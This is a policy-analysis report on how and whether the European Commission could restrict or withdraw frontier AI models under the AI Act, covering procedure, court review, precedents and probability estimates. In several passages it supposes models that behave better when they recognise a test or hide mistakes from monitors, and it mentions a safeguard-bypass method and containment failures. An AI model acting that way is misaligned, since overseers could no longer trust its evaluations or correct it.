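An order should also state how it will end. None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully covered matters such as when operation may resume, and Article 93 does not mention resumption. In the American case, access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. The Commission could set a similar condition in advance, which would give the provider something to work towards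 and make the order easier to defend.

### What must the Commission do before it issues an order?

Model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019), according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it to the provider without delay, and explain how to challenge it and by when. Before adopting the measure, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to comment.

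If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act before hearing the provider, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These rights should also apply to interim measures, so the provider should get a hearing, at least afterwards, even though the implementing regulation does not require one.

Access to the evidence is a bigger problem. The European Commission's implementing regulation grants access to the file only in proceedings that may lead to a fine, and the Commission can request a withdrawal without opening such proceedings. A company facing the loss of its whole EU market might get no file and 10 working days to reply, compared with the file and at least 21 days for a company facing a fine.

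A court would probably question such a difference. The regulation's preamble cites the right of access to one's file in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider would have a strong claim to see at least the test results behind the order, since it can hardly comment on an evaluation it has not read. Withholding them would gain the Commission little and give the provider an easy argument in court.

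### How would a court review the order?

The provider can ask the General Court to annul the order, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU courts annul only acts that have binding legal effects. The order would qualify even though the term used in Article 93 is "request", because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

Judges do not usually redo technical assessments. In *Pfizer*, a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the court looked only for manifest errors, misuse of powers and clear excesses of discretion. But in *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges also interpret the law themselves, including the phrase "serious and substantiated concern".

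A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that the AI Office should have run 5,000 tests instead of 3,000. It would do much better if it could show that the testers had removed the model's safeguards and then described the results as what ordinary customers would get, because a court could see that mistake without expertise in AI.

Even then, the mistake has to affect the decision's lawfulness. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged the Commission's decision to designate it a "gatekeeper", a status that brings extra duties under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms' market power. According to Lawyers Week, the General Court found some errors in the Commission's assessment but upheld the decision because they did not affect its lawfulness.

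ByteDance sued in November 2023, and the court took until 17 July 2024 to dismiss the action, even under its expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024). Anthropic, by comparison, replaced Claude Fable 5 with a new version in less than three months. A provider that wins after eight months may no longer want to sell the model, so it will probably ask the court to suspend the order while the case is pending.

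### Can a provider have the order suspended?

Suing does not by itself suspend an order. The President of the General Court (2024) explained in a ruling on ByteDance that EU acts are presumed lawful and that judges suspend them only exceptionally. A company seeking suspension must show that its case looks serious at first sight and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. If necessary, the judge then weighs the competing interests.

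ByteDance failed to show irreparable harm. It argued that it would have to reveal how it profiles TikTok users, but the President found only "abstract references" to confidential information, with no explanation of its content or value. ByteDance also had to publish only an overview, from which it could leave out business secrets. Its second argument was that limits on combining personal data would keep it out of a new market. But the company had not asserted serious and irreparable financial harm, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*, which adds that judges may consider the size of the whole group when they assess such harm.

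Amazon came closer to avoiding an obligation under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had designated its store as a very large online platform, which required Amazon to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. According to the Court of Justice's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the President of the General Court accepted in September 2023 that publication would probably cause serious and irreparable harm. He suspended the duty to publish the archive but not the duty to compile it.

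The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. According to LexisNexis, the main reasons were that Amazon's existence and long-term development were not in danger, and that a suspension would delay achieving the aims of the Digital Services Act. The interests behind the law therefore outweighed Amazon's.

A large AI developer would face the same difficulty. Judges usually treat lost revenue as harm that money can repair later, and a company such as Google would survive withdrawing one model from the EU. It would need a better argument, for instance that its business customers would move to a competitor and that specific obstacles would stop it from winning them back. A small European company that sells a single model mostly in the EU would have a much stronger claim, because a withdrawal could put it out of business. Either company would normally have to submit all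 its evidence, including contracts and accounts, with its application.

The weighing of interests would probably be harder for an AI developer than it was for Amazon. Suspending a duty to publish advertisements risks some delay in transparency, but putting a possibly dangerous model back on sale risks the harm that the order was meant to prevent. Pfizer also asked the court to suspend the antibiotics ban in 1999 and lost.

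A provider could still gain from applying for a suspension. Amazon obtained a provisional one three weeks after it applied, and did not have to publish its archive until about seven months after the duty would otherwise have begun, which is a long time in the life of an AI model. As the President did in Amazon's case, a judge might also suspend only part of an order, for example by letting existing hospital customers keep the model while it remains closed to everyone else.

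### Would a full withdrawal be proportionate?

Proportionality is probably the provider's best ground for annulment. The court asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm it causes is excessive.

Imagine the AI Office has tested a leading model sold through an app and an API. The model behaves better when it recognises a test, and it can do serious damage inside a computer network. It has caused no known harm. The Commission orders the provider to withdraw it from the EU indefinitely.

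The order would probably pass the suitability test, which requires a measure to contribute to its aim but not to remove every risk. The danger lies in European companies' networks, and a withdrawal would remove the model from them. The Commission would have more trouble if the weights were already public, or if it mainly feared attackers outside the EU.

The order could well fail the necessity test. The provider would propose keeping the chatbot and switching off everything that lets the model act by itself. The Commission could answer that API customers connect the model to their own tools, so the provider cannot fully control what the model can do. That is a good reason to limit the API to vetted customers, but a weak reason to ban an app that only answers questions.

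General product law also treats withdrawal as a last resort. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk if "no other effective means" can eliminate it. The regulation also lists milder steps, such as warnings and conditions for sale. These provisions do not apply to models, because Article 94 of the AI Act carries over only Article 18 of the regulation. A judge could still use these rules as a guide to what lawmakers consider reasonable.

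A court would weigh the losses to customers, which are certain and immediate, against a harm whose likelihood nobody knows. The precautionary principle lets the Commission act despite that uncertainty, but a time limit like the one in *Gowan* would make the order much easier to defend.

The order in this example would therefore probably fail on necessity. It would have a much better chance if the Commission had first requested limits on the API and the provider had refused or the limits had not worked.

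### Does it matter that similar models remain on sale?

A provider might object that withdrawing its model is pointless because competitors sell equally capable ones. Anthropic made this argument against the American order in June, when it pointed out that other public models had comparable capabilities.

The provider's argument is strongest when the danger comes from users. If criminals can switch to another model in minutes and get the same help, a withdrawal hardly reduces the number of attacks and may not even be a suitable measure. But the other model has to be equally capable and as easy to misuse, so one with much better safeguards does not support the provider's case.

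The argument is much weaker if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Two models may be equally good at programming while only one hides its mistakes from the people who monitor it. Withdrawing that one removes a risk that the other may not pose.

Alternatives can even make the order easier to defend on balance, because customers lose less if they can switch to a similar model, although the provider may lose more if they never return. But the Commission should not rely too heavily on alternatives. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, the existence of less risky products is not a reason to find that a product presents a serious risk. If a court applied the same idea to models, the Commission would have to show that the model was dangerous in itself, not just riskier than its rivals.

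The provider could also complain of unequal treatment if the Commission ordered it to withdraw its model but left a similar one alone. The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by testing the closest competing models too, although testing several frontier models at once would be a lot of work for the AI Office's small safety team.

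## How likely is the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model?

The author estimates about a 2% chance that the Commission will formally have a model withdrawn or recalled before the end of 2027. It is much more likely that a developer will choose to limit or delay a model in the EU after pressure from the Commission. European regulators have often obtained changes to online platforms and chatbots this way.

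### How regulators have used similar powers

#### X and Meta: slow cases about compliance

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest precedent. The Commission enforces it directly, and the largest online platforms must assess and mitigate systemic risks, much as AI developers must under Article 55 of the AI Act. Those duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against the social network X, on 18 December 2023.

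The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The fine came 718 days after the case opened and was the Commission's first formal finding that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act, according to PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). One of the three infringements concerned X's blue checkmarks, which misled users about which accounts were certified. The Commission did not accept X's proposed measures to remedy infringements until 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

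X's case is a good guide to how long a fine might take, but it doesn't help much in predicting withdrawals, because a misleading badge is too minor a violation to get a social network closed.

A case against Meta is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic may face. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta did not properly assess or mitigate the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened the proceedings in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier, and Meta can still reply. Scam advertisements are also easier to study than an unreleased model, since users can see them.

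#### TikTok Lite: a feature withdrawn under threat

The Commission moved much faster against TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission feared the programme was addictive, especially for children, and TikTok had not sent the risk assessment that the DSA requires before a platform launches such a feature.

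On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards programme. The suspension would have applied "pending the assessment of its safety", and TikTok had two days to respond, according to CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok*. On 24 April TikTok itself suspended the programme. It then promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch a similar one to get round that promise, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

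The TikTok case is the most relevant precedent for a developer that is unsure whether its product is safe. The commissioner in charge, Thierry Breton, threatened to suspend TikTok's rewards programme unless the company supplied "compelling proof of its safety" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024), even though nobody had proved that the programme was making people addicted.

However, TikTok could give up a new feature in two countries without losing much, while a frontier model may be its developer's main product. In TikTok's case, the Commission could also point to a missing document. A developer that has assessed its model thoroughly and reported its remaining doubts has not committed such an obvious breach. The DSA itself also gives the Commission the power to order interim measures, whereas the equivalent power over AI models has a doubtful legal basis.

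#### Grok: visible harm and no quick ban

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

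The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. It stated in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". It also warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments", according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. By then X had restricted the tool to paying subscribers and, under pressure from European regulators, announced further changes. A Commission official told reporters that these had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. The investigation still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened.

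Of the DSA cases, this one most resembles a model withdrawal, because it concerns a generative AI tool that people were already using to cause serious harm. There was little doubt that much of the content was illegal. If the Commission can spend ten months investigating such a case, it is unlikely to ban a model quickly over a harm that has not happened. X's changes may have made the case less urgent, but an AI developer threatened with a ban would probably make changes too.

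#### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against whole chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, 2023). Ten days earlier, a data breach had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions on transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training on it (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

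The order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek came even faster. The companies behind it told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announces an immediate limit on the processing of Italian users' data. The announcement is dated 30 January 2025, the day the reply arrived.

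For people in Italy, the ChatGPT order had much the same effect as a withdrawal. But the Garante was enforcing data protection law and did not have to decide what either model was capable of. A company could also meet the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT in a month. Nobody knows how to show within a month that a model would never deceive the people monitoring it, so an order on that ground could last much longer, which gives a regulator a reason to hesitate before issuing one.

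In November 2024, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and did not clear the company. The Commission would not have that problem, since it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Still, the emergency order changed OpenAI's practices within a month, while the fine came 19 months after that order and was annulled.

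The regulators moved fastest against companies that had supplied little or no useful information. TikTok had sent no risk assessment, and DeepSeek's owners denied that the law applied. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the AI Office's questions, so neither looks like an obvious candidate for an emergency order unless its replies prove seriously incomplete.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

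In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts of the safety staff differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds.

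The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presents these as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if every new post went to enforcement, the total would fall well short of one outside estimate of need. The organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams with all the new posts would come to:

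34 + 38 + 38 = 110

In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also struggled to gain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Access should be easier to get now that a refusal can lead to a fine, but the office still needs staff with the expertise to use it.

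The shortage probably limits how many cases the office can handle more than how severe a single case can be. The Italian authority acted within a day of DeepSeek's reply. An order based on a model's dangerous abilities takes more work, because someone has to test the model, consider milder measures and defend the results in court. Thirty-eight safety specialists, helped by outside experts, can do that for one or two models. If they are already busy with OpenAI and Anthropic, a third developer may escape close attention for months.

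Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI therefore wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, but it would make smaller developers less likely to face any formal measure, even if their safety work is worse.

### Stated intentions

The European Commission still prefers informal dialogue. Its spokesperson publicly mentioned recall in September, but described it as a measure for extreme cases. When enforcement began, Virkkunen warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

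The office's actions are better evidence than either kind of statement. Since the containment failures in the summer, each of its steps has been slightly more severe than the last. If the Commission continues this way, it will evaluate models, negotiate and perhaps accept commitments before it considers a restriction. Those steps could easily take most of 2027.

The mention of recall may still have had some effect. TikTok gave up its rewards programme after the Commission threatened to suspend it, and a developer negotiating with the AI Office knows that refusing a modest safeguard could lead to a harsher measure. But companies will take the threat less seriously if the Commission repeats it for years and never does more than request information.

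### Political pressure

American pressure makes severe measures less likely. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under another digital law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department announced on 24 September that it had applied to support X's court challenge to its DSA fine. A department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. That complaint would be more persuasive in a case about tests that American companies ran before release.

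So far the Commission has not backed down in public. It fined both companies despite the threats, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was ready to defend the X decision in court. The American pressure to scale back DSA enforcement, which Vergnolle describes as intense, may still have made the Commission slower or more lenient in ways outsiders cannot see.

A withdrawal would also hurt Europeans more than a fine on an American company would, because European hospitals, banks and software firms would lose a tool. McNeil writes that the EU now regards its deep reliance on American software companies as a weakness, and The Next Web points out that Europe has no industry-leading alternative. European customers could switch to another American model if the Commission withdrew only one. They would have far fewer options if it acted against several at once, so it is hard to imagine the Commission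 withdrawing models over a weakness that all frontier developers share.

The American government might object less to an order based on security. It acted against two of Anthropic's models itself in June, and members of Congress have since proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. If the American government and the Commission were both worried about the same model, restricting it in the EU would carry much less political risk. The Commission might also find it easier to restrict a Chinese model. The first formal restriction, if one comes, could therefore apply to a model from a company other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

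The European Parliament and civil society are pressing in the other direction. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog". In an open letter in July, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so that period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027.

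These demands raise the chance of formal proceedings much more than the chance of a withdrawal, because the Commission can open proceedings to show that it is serious without first proving a breach or taking anything away from European users.

### Likelihoods to the end of 2027

Christoph expects the AI Office's first choices to influence how seriously developers take the rules, but gives no probabilities. The figures below are this report's estimates, based on judgement. They cover early December 2026 to 31 December 2027 and count only outcomes that become public. The outcomes overlap, so the figures do not add up to 100%.

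The last column gives the chance of each outcome when the only ground for action is disclosed uncertainty. This means the developer has said it cannot be sure about its model, but there has been no incident, no other sign of a breach and no worrying test result from the AI Office.

| Outcome | Likelihood | On disclosed uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens formal proceedings against a model provider | 90% | 5% |
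| It makes a provider's commitments binding | 30% | 4% |
| It fines a provider | 7% | Under 1% |
| It formally requests mitigations after an evaluation | 15% | Practically none, because the evaluation itself must raise the concern |
| A provider restricts or delays a model in the EU under pressure, without a formal order | 35% | 8% |
| The Commission formally restricts a model or orders a delay | 6% | Under 1% |
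| It formally has a model withdrawn or recalled | 2% | About 0.1% |

#### Proceedings, commitments and fines

Formal proceedings are very likely because the Commission is already preparing them, according to Stanciuc, and it has more than a year to decide. The main reasons it might not open a case are the Act's exemption for testing, American pressure, and the possibility that the companies offer acceptable commitments first.

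The early DSA cases give a rough starting point for commitments. The Commission opened six cases between December 2023 and May 2024, and one of them, on TikTok Lite, had ended in binding commitments by August 2024, less than eight months after the first case opened. If two cases against AI developers each had the same one-in-six chance, the chance that at least one would end this way is:

1 − (5/6)² ≈ 31%

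Six cases are a very small sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice and seem fairly willing to cooperate, but they may prefer informal promises, which are easier to change. These considerations roughly cancel out. The Commission likes to settle when it can. When it fined X in December 2025, it also closed a case against TikTok in return for commitments, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025).

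A fine by the end of 2027 is unlikely because there is little time. At the speed of the X case, proceedings opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. The 7% estimate mainly reflects the chance of a narrower case. The Commission could, for example, fine a company for an incomplete answer to a request for information without having to prove that its whole risk assessment was poor.

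#### Mitigations and voluntary limits

A formal request for mitigations requires an evaluation first, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 is perhaps 50%. If one takes place, there is perhaps a 30% chance that it leads to a formal request, because the results may not be clear enough, or the provider may add the safeguards before the Commission has to insist. Together that gives:

0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

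Voluntary limits are more likely than a Commission order. TikTok suspended its rewards programme and X changed Grok without waiting for a final decision. AI developers release new models every few months and often give them to a small group of customers first, so they could delay a European release by a few more weeks or leave out a risky feature with little disruption. The estimate would be higher if it included private arrangements, but outsiders could not tell whether those had happened.

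#### Restriction and withdrawal

The chance of a formal restriction depends largely on whether there is a serious incident in the EU that investigators trace to a model on sale, for example an AI agent that disables a hospital's computers. The chance of this before the end of 2027 is perhaps 20%. After such an incident, a formal restriction might have a 20% chance, and without one only 3%:

(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 6%

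For withdrawal or recall, the corresponding chances are perhaps 7% after an incident and 0.5% without one:

(0.2 × 0.07) + (0.8 × 0.005) ≈ 2%

Even a serious incident would probably not lead to a formal order, mainly because the developer would have strong reasons to act first. It would want to limit the damage, its liability and the harm to its reputation, and it could switch off a feature or the whole model within hours. The Commission would then have little left to order and would struggle to show that a harsher measure was necessary. An order would be more likely if the company kept selling the model unchanged.

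Someone who expects AI capabilities to advance very quickly in 2027 should put the chance of a serious incident above 20%. At 50%, the same method gives about a 12% chance of a restriction and a 4% chance of a withdrawal.

### If the only ground is disclosed uncertainty

All of these outcomes are much less likely if the Commission has only a developer's statement of uncertainty. The AI Office could ask questions about the statement or even test the model, but it has little reason to start a legal dispute with a company that has disclosed its doubts when others have had actual incidents. X, by contrast, got into trouble over Grok after leaving it out of its risk reports.

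Voluntary limits remain the most likely form of restriction, as the TikTok Lite case suggests. The AI Office could ask a developer to wait until outsiders had tested a particular ability, and the developer might agree. This is still fairly unlikely (8%), because every frontier developer has similar doubts and none would want to be the only one to delay.

The 5% estimate for proceedings assumes that the company makes only an ordinary statement about the limits of testing. If it instead told the AI Office that it could not show a risk to be acceptable, and kept selling the model without further safeguards, it would probably be in breach, and the chance of proceedings might be one in three. The chance of a withdrawal would rise much less, perhaps to 1%, because the Commission would almost certainly request safeguards first.

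### What would change these estimates?

A provider's refusal to cooperate would probably raise the chances of restriction or withdrawal the most. If a model had damaged a European company's network and its developer then denied the AI Office access or ignored a request for mitigation, the chance of a formal restriction might rise to 50% and that of a withdrawal to 20%. The Commission could show that it had tried milder measures, and it would look powerless if it did nothing more.

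A formal restriction might become about 15% likely, even without an incident, if the AI Office's testers found that a model could carry out a serious attack and behaved better when it recognised a test. A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel would show that experts were worried, but it would have a smaller effect because the office would still have to test the model.

A plan to release a very capable model's weights could also force the Commission to decide early, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Such a release is now plausible. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web. If a developer already sold such a model through an API and announced that it would publish the weights without a proper risk assessment, the Commission would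 have a strong reason to request a delay.

A restriction would become less likely if the General Court annulled the fine against X in a ruling that limited how the Commission treats American companies, if the EU left the 38 new posts out of its 2027 budget, or if Washington linked AI enforcement to tariffs. In September Regnier said that a DSA case would not affect broader relations with the United States. Taking a leading American model off the European market would test that claim much more severely than a €120 million fine.
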